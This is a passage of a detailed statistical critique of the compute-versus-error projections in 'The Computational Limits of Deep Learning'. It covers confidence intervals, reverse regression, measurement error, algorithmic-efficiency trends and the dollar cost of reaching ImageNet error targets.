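| ImageNet, network operations | 51 | 9 (7–13.9) | 80 | 12.1 (10.6–14.1) |
| ImageNet, hardware burden | 13 | 14 (8–53)* | 104 | 10.8 (9.5–12.3) |
| MS COCO, hardware burden | 33 | About 50 (29–105)* | 20 | 16.0 (13.0–21.3) |
| SQuAD 1.1, hardware burden | 16 | 7.7 (5.5–12.7)* | 12 | 10.5 (8.3–14.3) |
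| CoNLL 2003, hardware burden | 13 | About 50 (33–270)* | 12 | 37.2 (20.4–200) |
| WMT 2014 (English to French), hardware burden | 13 | About 50 (26–117)* | 14 | No reliable estimate |

The intervals marked with an asterisk were calculated from the paper's F statistics and are not in the paper itself. In a regression with one explanatory variable, √F is the slope divided by its standard error. The interval for the exponent therefore runs from α/(1 + t/√F) to α/(1 − t/√F), where t depends on the sample size and is about 2.2 for 13 models. For the three exponents given as "around 50", the calculation uses the more exact values implied by the paper's projections, roughly 45 for COCO, 59 for CoNLL and 42 for translation.

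A symmetric interval for the slope becomes an asymmetric interval for the exponent. For CoNLL in the 2022 version, halving the error could take from 1.4 million to 10^60 times the compute. If the interval for a slope includes zero, the exponent has no upper limit.

The two COCO intervals do not overlap. Sampling error alone would rarely produce such a large change, so at least one interval must leave out some other source of uncertainty. The two estimates used different samples and different definitions of hardware burden, and 7 of the 20 values in 2022 were converted from network operations. For SQuAD, the score changed from F1 to exact match, so its two exponents are not comparable.

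In small samples, a few models can determine the slope. In August 2020, a reader reviewed the study in a blog post also titled *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. He noticed that in one of the graphs of F1 scores, the upward trend came almost entirely from three models in the top right corner. Among the models with less compute, F1 scores tended to fall as compute increased.

### Rebuilding the factor of 10^5

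Thompson and colleagues presented the ninth power and the 10^5-fold increase for ImageNet together in their 2020 research brief, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, without mentioning that they come from different fits. The coefficients in the full paper's supplement make it possible to trace the second figure. With hardware burden H in gigaflops, the line through 13 models is

log₁₀ E = 0.10 − 0.07 × log₁₀ H

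Solving for H gives 10^14.8 gigaflops at 11.5% error and 10^20.0 at 5%, compared with published figures of 10^14 and 10^19. Rounded coefficients could easily account for the difference in level, and in both pairs compute rises by about five orders of magnitude between the two error rates. The line for network operations gives 10^3.9 and 10^7.2, which match neither the published levels nor the size of the rise.

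The slope of 0.07 has a standard error of 0.02. With 13 models, the 95% interval is 0.07 ± 2.2 × 0.02, or 0.026 to 0.114. The next table shows how the projection varies over this range.

| Slope | Exponent | Increase in compute for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.114 | 8.8 | 1,500 times |
| 0.07 | 14.3 | 150,000 times |
| 0.026 | 38 | About 10^14 times |

The standard error is also rounded. The F statistic of 9.06 implies a standard error of about 0.023, which widens the range to between 1,000 and 10^19 times. The 99% confidence interval for the slope includes zero, so at that level the data from these 13 models are not enough to rule out that extra compute makes no difference.

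For comparison, the headline exponent's interval of 7 to 13.9 gives a 340- to 110,000-fold increase in compute. The two ranges overlap widely, so the data do not show that the two measures of compute lead to different answers. But the study's most quoted projection is based on the less certain fit, and the paper gives no range for that projection.

The 2022 projection has a much narrower published interval, which understates the uncertainty. The projected increase of 567 times corresponds to an exponent of 10.8, again from the hardware-burden line. The interval of 9.5 to 12.3, about 13% on either side, gives a range of 270 to 1,400 times, but it treats the many converted hardware values as if they were measurements. The conversion line explains 84% of the variance, and if it rests on only 11 models, its slope is uncertain by about a third in either direction, and that uncertainty carries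 over to the exponent.

All these ranges describe the average line, not an individual model. In the 13-model fit, models typically lie 0.11 from the line on the logarithmic error scale. Dividing by the slope converts this to 1.6 orders of magnitude of compute, a factor of nearly 40. For the 2022 hardware fit, the factor is about 5. In the 2022 version, the compute in each projection's "today" row can also be calculated from the fitted line, so a team whose best model lies well off the line would start from a different point.

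### Predicting error or predicting compute

The authors predicted error from compute. Someone else could predict compute from error, which minimises the horizontal distances from the points to the line instead of the vertical ones. The product of the two slopes always equals R², the share of variance explained, so the second method gives

α = R²/β

For the 13 ImageNet models, this exponent is 0.45/0.07, or about 6.4, instead of 14.3. The increase in compute needed to reach 5% error falls from 150,000 times to about 200 times, with the same data and the same straight-line form. The table shows both exponents for several fits. The last column is not in the paper.

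| Fit | R² | Exponent when predicting error | Exponent when predicting compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, network operations (2020) | 0.43 | 9 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, hardware burden (2020) | 0.45 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| MS COCO, hardware burden (2020) | 0.29 | 45 | 13 |
| ImageNet, network operations (2022) | 0.71 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet, hardware burden (2022) | 0.70 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| MS COCO, hardware burden (2022) | 0.81 | 16.0 | 13 |

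The paper's regression estimates the expected error of a model trained with a given amount of compute. The reverse regression estimates how much compute models with a given error typically used. If compute had no effect on error, the first method would give an infinite exponent, since no amount of compute would lower the error. The second would give an exponent of zero, since models with low error would have used no more compute than the others.

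A projection estimates what would happen if researchers added compute, even though it starts from an error target and solves for compute. Regressing error on compute, as the paper does, is correct for that purpose if the compute figures are accurate and nothing else that affects error varies with compute. Regressing compute on error is correct if all the scatter comes from mistakes in the compute figures rather than differences between designs. Neither set of conditions holds here, so neither exponent can be taken as correct.

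The published COCO exponent fell from about 50 in the 2020 version to 16 in the 2022 version, but it is 13 in both when compute is the predicted variable. This is what one would expect if noisy compute figures had inflated the published 2020 exponent and the 2022 data were cleaner. The match may also be a coincidence, since the two samples differ in other ways.

### Mistakes in the compute figures

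Random mistakes in the error rates scatter the points vertically and leave the expected slope unchanged. Random mistakes in compute spread the points sideways, which flattens the line and raises the exponent. If the mistakes are unrelated to the true values, then on average

fitted slope = true slope × (V − v)/V

where V is the variance of the recorded log compute and v is the part of it due to mistakes.

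The published coefficients are enough to calculate V for the 13 ImageNet models. The recorded compute has a standard deviation of about 1.4 orders of magnitude. The following table lists the corrected exponent for mistakes of different typical sizes, where the typical size is one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale.

| Typical mistake in compute | Corrected exponent | Increase in compute for 5% error |
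|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 150,000 times |
| Factor of 2 | 13.6 | 82,000 times |
| Factor of 3 | 12.5 | 34,000 times |
| Factor of 10 | 6.6 | 250 times |

Compute estimates could plausibly be off by a factor of two or three, because training runs use very different shares of their hardware's peak speed and papers often describe running times vaguely. The reverse regression would be right only if tenfold errors were typical. Measurement error therefore probably explains part of the high exponent, but most of the scatter must come from real differences between the models. Correcting for measurement error also doesn't reduce sampling error, which remains the larger problem with 13 models.

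If a researcher can estimate the size of the measurement errors in both variables, Deming regression gives a line between the two extremes. Rechecking the compute of a few models from their code or training logs would provide an estimate of the errors in compute.

### The most efficient models

A line fitted to average performance is affected by models that used compute poorly, but a forecaster may care more about the lowest error anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. Thompson and colleagues therefore also ran quantile regressions on ImageNet, which place the line so that about 10% of models have a lower error than it predicts for their compute. The fit weights the distance to a model below the line nine times as heavily as the distance to a model above it.

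The exponent was 11 in the 2020 version, compared with 9 for the average line. In the 2022 version it was 11.9 (interval 10.6 to 13.5), almost the same as for the average line.

In 2022 the two lines differed mainly in their level. According to the coefficients, the efficient models on the quantile line would reach 5% error with about a sixth of the compute required on the average line. Reducing error from 9% to 5% would still multiply the required compute by about 1,100 on the quantile line, compared with 1,200 on the average line, using the same measure of compute. The quantile line is therefore the better choice for estimating the total compute needed to reach a target, but both lines give similar estimates of the increase.

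Only about 5 of the 51 models in the 2020 sample, and 8 of the 80 in the 2022 sample, would lie below such a line. Some of these may look efficient only because someone underestimated their compute. The quantile regressions also predict error from compute, so they do not show whether that direction or the reverse is appropriate.

### Uncertainty outside the intervals

The usual formula for a confidence interval treats every model as an independent observation. But many of the ImageNet models are versions of the same few designs, and versions of one design tend to lie on the same side of the line. The 80 models therefore provide less information than 80 unrelated ones would, and the correct intervals are probably wider than the formula gives. Bootstrapping can account for this if the researcher resamples whole families, each containing all the versions of one design, instead of single models.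 The researcher draws many such samples at random, refits the line to each and reports the range of exponents.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) uses a version of the bootstrap to estimate how the best model size grows with compute. The researchers made copies of the measured losses with realistic noise added, found the best model sizes again for each copy, and fitted a power law to each set of results. They took the uncertainty intervals from the spread of the fitted curves.

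A faster method, which *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* uses for predicted benchmark performance, calculates how much the prediction changes when each coefficient changes slightly. This method can be inaccurate when the prediction is an amount of compute and the slope is shallow. In the 13-model fit, applying it to the logarithm of the compute increase gives a range of about 80 to 3 × 10^8 times, whereas converting the ends of the slope's interval gives 1,500 to 10^14 times.

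The choice of data adds further uncertainty. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that nearly all of its fitted parameters were sensitive to the range of data included, and notes that confidence intervals should in principle reflect this. A researcher can check for this sensitivity by refitting the line without the smallest models, then without the largest, and comparing the slopes.

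The published exponents also assume an error floor of zero, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a wrong floor can distort the exponent. But estimating the floor from the same data makes the fit more ambiguous, because a higher floor with a steeper slope can match the points about as well as a lower floor with a shallower one. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes this as a Rashomon effect, in which quite different coefficients fit nearly equally well. It proposes calculating guaranteed limits on how well any coefficients within a given range can fit, instead of searching for a single best set.

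Fitting software can also produce misleading intervals. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals as narrow as those in the original Chinchilla paper would have required over 600,000 experiments, when the team had probably run fewer than 500. The software had stopped before it found the best fit. Straight-line regression avoids this problem because it has an exact solution, but most equations with a floor do not have one.

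### Reporting an estimate

Many scaling studies omit the information needed to check them. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers and found that 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 provided analysis code and 17 provided scores or trained models. Most of those that gave the number of data points had fewer than 50 for each curve. Li and colleagues offer a checklist for controlled experiments, covering the equation, training, data collection and fitting. A projection from other teams' published models needs a somewhat different one:

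1. Publish the error and compute of every model, and mark which compute figures are measured, estimated or converted from another measure.
2. For each headline number, name the fit it comes from, with the measure of compute and the number of models. Give the coefficients and standard errors to at least three significant figures.
3. Report a range for the projected compute as well as for the slope. If the slope's interval includes zero, say that the data set no upper limit.
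4. Give the exponent from both regression directions, and explain which question the projection is meant to answer. Estimate the typical mistake in the compute figures and show how much it changes the result.
5. Refit the curve without each model in turn, without each family in turn, and with several plausible error floors. Report the lowest and highest exponents.
6. If the projection concerns the best models, add a quantile regression and report how many models lie below the line.
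7. State how far the target lies beyond the data, and test the fit on larger models that it did not include. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can safely cover.

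## Allowing for efficiency gains over time

The compute needed for a given error rate falls as researchers find better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a shift of the whole compute-versus-capability curve to the left. Both versions of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, by Thompson and colleagues, add the publication year to the ImageNet regression and find that three years of better methods are equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute. But their projections leave the year out, so the 2022 version's estimate of 10^26 FLOP for 5% error is the same for a model trained in 2023 as for one trained in 2035.

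The omission matters because the conclusion in the 2020 version depended on current trends continuing, and falling compute requirements were one of the trends the authors had measured. If those requirements fell by a factor of ten every three years, better methods would achieve the 10^5-fold gain in the 2020 version in 15 years and the 567-fold gain in the 2022 version in about eight. Neither calculation is in the paper, and both apply a trend in network operations to a projection based on hardware burden.

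### What waiting would save

The 2022 regression with a year term has the form

log₁₀ E = a − 0.065 × log₁₀ C − 0.022 × T

where T is the publication year and C is measured by network operations. For a team that waits t years before training, the required increase in compute from error E₁ to error E₂ is

log₁₀(C₂/C₁) = (log₁₀(E₁/E₂) − 0.022 × t) / 0.065

For a drop in error from 9% to 5%, log₁₀(E₁/E₂) is 0.255. The table shows the result for different waiting times. The paper does not include this calculation, and its coefficients are rounded.

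| Years of waiting | Increase in compute for 5% error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 times |
| 3 | 800 times |
| 5 | 170 times |
| 8 | 17 times |
| 12 | None |

The first row uses the paper's exponent of 15.5. The rounded slope of 0.065 gives 8,500.

The wait until no extra compute is needed is 0.255/0.022, or 11.6 years, so it depends only on the yearly coefficient. The rise in explained variance from 71% to 82% implies a standard error of about 0.003 for that coefficient, which gives a 95% interval of 9 to 16 years for the wait. The 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* has a yearly coefficient of −0.04, which would take the error from 11.5% to 5% in nine years. A model with unchanged compute per pass would therefore reach the target in about 2029. The 2022 coefficients, which refer to compute over the whole of training, give a date of about 2034.

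Methods can improve while spending on compute grows. Suppose compute grew fourfold a year, the rate Sevilla and colleagues found for notable AI systems. Better methods would then lower log₁₀ E by 0.022 a year and added compute would lower it by 0.039, so the error would reach 5% in a little over four years, with about 330 times the compute.

This equation has no error floor, so it implies that a model with today's compute would reach even 1% error after 43 years.

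### What the curve without a year includes

Thompson and colleagues argue that a curve fitted to many teams' models already captures innovation. Comparing the two regressions shows how much. Adding the year reduced the slope for compute by 0.017, from 0.082 to 0.065. In ordinary regression, this difference equals the yearly coefficient, 0.022, times the average number of years by which publication dates rise with each tenfold increase in compute. ImageNet models with ten times the compute therefore appeared 0.017/0.022 years later on average, or about nine months. The slope of the simpler curve thus includes about nine months of better methods for every tenfold increase in compute.

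On the simpler curve, cutting error from 9% to 5% takes about 1,200 times as much compute, or 3.1 factors of ten. The curve therefore includes roughly 2.4 years of better methods, however long the increase in compute takes. Its compute estimate would be too low if researchers reached 5% within a year, and far too high if they took ten years.

A forecaster should not apply the full yearly trend to the simpler curve, because that counts some of the gains twice. This double counting is partly why dividing the 567-fold gain by the trend gave eight years, while the regression with a year term gives nearly twelve.

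The paper's main reply to the criticism is that compute still matters once the regression includes time. This is correct, since the slope of 0.065 has a standard error of 0.005 and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper concludes that better methods do not relieve the growth in computing needs, because designers use both better methods and more compute each year. This describes the past well, but it doesn't establish how much compute a fixed target will require later. The same regression can show that lowering error takes much more compute in any one year and that the compute needed to reach a given error falls every year.

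### Do the gains reach the best models?

The second reply, in the 2020 version, is that efficiency gains may help researchers match old results more than set new records. It cites *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, published earlier that year by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They retrained 15 popular open-source models with few changes to the settings and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute required fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months.

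AlexNet's accuracy was far behind the best by 2019, so this result leaves the authors' question open. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that the required compute halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 6.7 months for 80% and every 5.4 months for 84%. If efficiency gains mainly helped models behind the frontier, the halving times should get longer at higher accuracies, but they got shorter.

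At 88% accuracy, the halving time for required compute was only 0.67 months, which is not a sound basis for projection. Early methods might never have reached that accuracy with any amount of compute, so the estimated requirement quickly drops from an enormous figure to an ordinary one. The choice of accuracy threshold can therefore change the measured trend by a factor of ten.

### Separating methods, compute and data

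To avoid choosing a threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one equation to all accuracies. They extended the 2020 dataset of Thompson and colleagues to 124 ImageNet models, with at most three from any paper. They left out re-implementations, which may benefit from newer software, and designs found by automated search. Their equation for accuracy P, apart from random scatter, is

P = σ(C) × σ(D), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

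Here C and D stand for how well a model is supplied with compute and with data:

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

Compute and images are multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and 1.28 million training images.

| Coefficient | Compute part (C) | Data part (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.889 | 1.783 |
| Gain per year | 0.159 | 0.019 |
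| Gain per unit of ln(compute) or ln(images) | 0.154 | 0.063 |

For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%. Its actual accuracy was about 63%.

One year of better methods raises C by 0.159. Getting the same gain from compute alone would require raising the logarithm of compute by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, which means multiplying compute by 2.8. The compute needed to reach a given C therefore halves about every eight months. The published estimate, averaged over many resampled versions of the data, is nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Better use of data contributed much less, and its yearly gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

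The interval for the halving time, 4 to 25 months, is very wide for a forecast. If the required compute halves every nine months, it falls by a factor of about 100 over five years. With a halving time of 25 months the factor is 5, and with 4 months it is about 33,000.

The separate data part also limits the accuracy that a model can reach with any amount of compute, since P cannot exceed σ(D). With 3 billion training images, the size of the largest set that Zhai and colleagues used, the coefficients for 2022 give D = 1.783 + 0.19 + 0.49, or 2.46, and a maximum accuracy of 92%. By this estimate, reaching an error of 5% that year would have required more or better data. But the limit is uncertain. Varying only the starting value within its 95% interval moves the limit between 87% and 95%, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the equation far outside their data.

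They then split the improvement between pairs of models into shares for compute, data and year. Because the equation is not linear, compute's share depends on whether compute changes before or after the other two. They therefore calculated each share for every possible order and took the average, which game theory calls the Shapley value.

| Comparison | Better methods | More compute | More data |
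|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | None |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

BiT-L and ViT-e are large, later models trained on many additional images. Across all comparisons, methods contributed between 25% and 71% of the improvement, and Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that methods and compute mattered about equally.

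The declining share of methods does not show that methods improved more slowly, so it does not support the second reply. The equation assumes that methods improve at a constant yearly rate, so their share can fall only because compute and data grew faster or because gains in one part of the equation were worth less by then. Erdil and Besiroglu say they had too few early models to test whether the rate changed.

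### Language models

Thompson later helped to estimate the same trend for language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text and had enough information to use 231 models. They started from the Chinchilla formula for the loss L and let its terms for model size N and training data D shrink each year:

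L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b × t)

where t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. After comparing about 90 variants by their ability to predict models left out of the fit, they estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten best variants together gave a similar 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6.

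Ho and colleagues extended the trend over 2014 to 2023 and got a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Using a Shapley calculation, they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and the rest to better methods. Methods account for a smaller share here than in image classification. They caution that their data don't directly show a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000.

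A December 2025 paper by Ho and other researchers, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, puts the gain at about sixfold a year, which means a halving time of 4.6 months. The estimates look like this when converted to the same units:

| Estimate | Task | Halving time | Fall in required compute over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, at AlexNet's accuracy | 16 months | 13 times |
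| Thompson and colleagues (2022 version) | ImageNet | 11 months | 49 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet | 9 months | 100 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text | 8.4 months | 140 times |
| Ho and others (2025) | AI benchmarks | 4.6 months | 7,800 times |

The ImageNet estimates are fairly close to each other, though two of them share much of their data. The faster language-model rates are a poor basis for the ImageNet projection because they concern different tasks and later periods.

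### Do better methods need more compute?

The third reply in the 2020 version is that developing better methods may itself require more computing power. The 2020 version included no evidence for this, but later research supports it in two ways.

Some methods save compute only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, again including Thompson, looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the standard kind of network before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate effects would have given 21.7, so combining published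 improvements this way overstates the total.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a modest target to 29 times at a stricter one, because its error fell along a steeper line. They found almost no such difference between a modern Transformer and one without the later improvements. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the gains were:

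| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes | 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms. With a budget of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would be about 20-fold. On this account, efficiency improved quickly largely because budgets grew, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute would also slow progress in methods.

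Their own extrapolation is long, since the largest network they trained had 29 million parameters. The total also depends heavily on the LSTM's slope, which better-tuned training might have improved. The result is about language, but image classification offers at least one similar case. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a tiny vision transformer did poorly when limited to the compute of a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits.

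Efficiency gains that depend on scale weaken the waiting example. Its equation lowers the line by the same distance at every level of compute, so a team that keeps its budget fixed for 12 years gets the full benefit. If most of the gain comes from steeper lines, that team gets much less. But the same evidence also weakens the second reply, because gains from steeper lines are largest for the models with the most compute.

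Finding new methods takes compute as well, since researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With a tenth of the research compute, the same staff would progress at 10^(−0.45), or about 35%, of the original pace. The exponents are assumed rather than measured, but under any formula of this kind, the efficiency trend depends on how much compute the field has for experiments. A limit on compute for the final training run would therefore slow efficiency gains less than a limit on all computing.

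Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling experiments on language models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The company's largest models could still have used more, as a reply to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out.

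Kaplan's statement is consistent with the finding that compute contributed more than methods up to 2023, because it covers a later period and because capabilities also depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, which Ho and colleagues' loss figures do not cover. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Methods can account for most of the gain per training run while researchers still need large amounts of compute to find them. Thompson and colleagues' curve is therefore a poor guide to the size of future training runs, although their third reply was probably right.

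### The year as a stand-in for methods

The year term in a regression captures the effect of everything that improved over time and is not in the equation, including cleaner training data, better-tuned settings and growing familiarity with how the benchmark is labelled. It is therefore not a direct measure of improvement in methods.

Two models from the same year can differ greatly in efficiency, as Mertens and colleagues found even within single companies. A later model can even be less efficient than an earlier one. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares Gopher, a 2021 language model, with two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts, with roughly a tenth of the compute they used. A halving time of 8.4 months implies that the 2023 models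 should have needed about a seventh of Gopher's compute, so the trend is wrong by a factor of about 70 for this comparison.

Compute also tends to rise over time, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Ho and colleagues list this among the main limits of their study. The problem is less severe in the ImageNet data, where the two regressions imply a correlation of only about 0.5 between publication year and the logarithm of compute. But many of the compute figures probably contain mistakes, which would make the year term absorb part of the effect of compute.

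The rate of improvement also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each word. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who wants to know how much less compute it will take to match today's best model should not use a trend that starts from an outdated method.

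Adding a year term requires a second extrapolation. The waiting example extends the compute curve beyond the best model, and it also extends a trend measured over roughly ten years by another twelve. The trend could slow as researchers run out of easy improvements, or speed up when someone finds a new design. According to Gundlach and colleagues, most of the gain in language models came from a single design change, and a smooth yearly rate can't be used to predict when the next one will come.

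Researchers could use the trend more carefully than either version of the study did. They could fit the ImageNet regression to models published before 2019, with and without a year term, and check which fit better predicts the errors of later models. Adding a term for the year multiplied by log compute would test whether the slope became steeper over time. Adding the year to the quantile regression, which follows the most efficient models, would test the second reply directly. When researchers make a projection, they should state the year in which they assume the training will take place and give a range that includes the uncertainty in the yearly rate.

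## Converting compute into money and checking the projection against events

Dividing projected compute by the number of operations a dollar buys gives its cost. Thompson and colleagues took their method from Strubell and colleagues, who estimated training costs from the rental prices of cloud processors. For the 2022 version, they priced NVIDIA's V100 processor and checked the price against 2022 rates. The table shows the power-law results for the first target on each benchmark, with the compute from the 2020 version converted from gigaflops.

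| Benchmark and error target | Compute (2020) | Cost (2020) | Compute (2022) | Cost (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% | 10^28 | $10^11 | 10^26 | $10^9 |
| MS COCO, 30% | 10^32 | $10^15 | 10^23 | $10^6 |
| SQuAD 1.1, 2% | 10^24 | $10^7 | 10^29 | $10^12 |
| CoNLL 2003, 2% | 10^52 | $10^35 | 10^39 | $10^22 |
| WMT 2014, 30% | 10^32 | $10^15 | No projection | No projection |

Every row in both versions works out to about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The projected cost of reaching 5% error on ImageNet therefore fell from $100 billion to $1 billion because refitting the curve lowered the compute estimate, not because chips became cheaper.

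The reduction came from a lower starting error and a smaller exponent. Both versions put the best existing ImageNet model at about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million, but its error was 11.5% in 2020 and 9.0% in 2022. With the published 2020 exponent of 14.3, starting from 9.0% lowers the required increase in compute from 150,000 times to about 4,500 times. The 2022 exponent of 10.8 lowers it further, to about 570 times. The total reduction is about 260-fold, but it looks like a hundredfold in the table because the figures there are rounded to powers of ten.

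In their October 2021 IEEE Spectrum article, Thompson and colleagues gave the larger estimate, $100 billion and a month's worth of New York City's carbon emissions. They published the revised curve nine months later. The SQuAD projection instead rose from $10 million to $1 trillion, probably because the scoring changed.

### The same sum at lower prices

For rented processors, the conversion is

FLOP per dollar = rated speed (FLOP per second) × 3,600 / price per hour

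The ImageNet projection is measured in hardware burden, which already includes idle capacity, so the price per operation must also be based on the hardware's rated speed. Basing the price on the speed that training runs actually reach would count idle capacity twice. Patterson and colleagues measured speeds of 20% to 63% of peak, and using those speeds would overstate the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 5.

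Two rough calculations indicate how much the cost may have fallen by 2026. According to the 2022 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, the compute per dollar of Google's TPU chips rose about 1.5 times between 2017 and 2019. Four years at that pace would have raised 10^17 FLOP per dollar to 2.25 × 10^17. The second calculation assumes a chip with a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP per second that rents for $2 an hour, which gives 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The speed and price are round numbers chosen for illustration. The speed is also generous for this comparison, because chips reach it only in low-precision arithmetic, while the 2020 version used 32-bit ratings.

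| FLOP per dollar | Cost of 10^26 FLOP (2022 estimate) | Cost of 10^28 FLOP (2020 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 (both versions) | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| 2.25 × 10^17 | $440 million | $44 billion |
| 1.8 × 10^18 | $56 million | $5.6 billion |

Each figure covers one successful training run and excludes failed attempts and the cost of running the finished model. The choice between the two curves changes the cost by a factor of 100, more than the full range of prices does. The 1% target is unaffordable at any plausible price. The 2020 version put the cost of reaching that target at $10^20, roughly a million times the world's yearly economic output.

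### The authors' defence and the first objections

The authors answered "Yes and no" to the question of whether such a long extrapolation was reasonable. They conceded that the predictions were not precise, but wrote that with results so large, the predictions "don't need to be" to show that the trend was unsustainable. This holds for ImageNet, where even $1 billion is far more than anyone is likely to pay for one image classifier, but not for COCO, where the revision cut the cost of the first target from a quadrillion dollars to a million, an ordinary research budget for a large company.

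They also described cases where cost was already limiting what people did. DeepMind's researchers avoided trying several designs for one component of their StarCraft II system because training was too expensive. OpenAI found a mistake in its implementation of GPT-3, which cost over $4 million to train, but left it uncorrected for the same reason. A European supermarket chain dropped a system that predicted sales markedly better than its predecessor. These examples show that costs affected decisions in 2021, but they don't support any particular exponent.

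A month after the article appeared, four researchers discussed it in AIhub's *Are deep learning's returns diminishing?* (2021). Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University called it "way too premature" and expected costs to fall as people learned to make networks smaller. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University thought the field was in a temporary phase of brute force and that theory would eventually show how to remove the redundancy in large networks. He would be "amazed" if researchers were still spending this kind of money in ten years. Both objected that the trend would change, a possibility allowed for in the article, but neither questioned the fitted curve or how far it had been extended.

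Dietterich also called the article misleading about specialised chips. He recalled it as saying that nobody used them, and objected that Google did all its computing on TPUs. But the article listed TPUs among the chips already in wide use, and described other hardware, such as optical and quantum computers, as having little impact so far. Dietterich also estimated that Google's work would cost at least ten times as much on standard graphics processors. If so, a dollar conversion based on the V100 overstates the cost for a company with its own chips by about the same factor.

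### The ImageNet record by late 2026

The Spectrum article presented the yearly trend, which pointed to 5% error by about 2025, as what past gains might suggest. It then used the compute curve to explain why error was unlikely to fall that fast.

The record in the 2022 version comes from *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), in which Google researchers trained a 2.1-billion-parameter network on labelled pictures and on captioned pictures from the web. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the network reached an error of 9.0%. If the best error had kept falling as fast as it did between the study's two versions, it would reach 5% in the first half of 2027.

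Progress slowed almost at once. In early 2023, *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* introduced Lion, a procedure, discovered by a computer search, for adjusting parameters during training. Using Lion to train an existing Google model, BASIC, improved the record by 0.1 percentage points, less than the test's standard error of about 0.13 points. Lion's larger benefit was cutting the compute for pre-training on Google's labelled pictures by up to a factor of five.

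Two later results are much better, but there are reasons to doubt them. *OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023) reports 92.4% accuracy on ImageNet for one network trained on images, video, audio, text and three-dimensional data, compared with 91.1% for BASIC. An ordinary vision transformer of about the same size reached 89.1%, so Srivastava and Sharma credited the improvement to what the network had learned from other kinds of data. *OmniVec2* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2025) reports that the network's successor reached 93.6% after fine-tuning, an error of 6.4%. But elsewhere the paper gives the successor's ImageNet accuracy as 89.3%. The 93.6% is also its score on Kinetics-400, a video test, so one of the figures may be a copying mistake.

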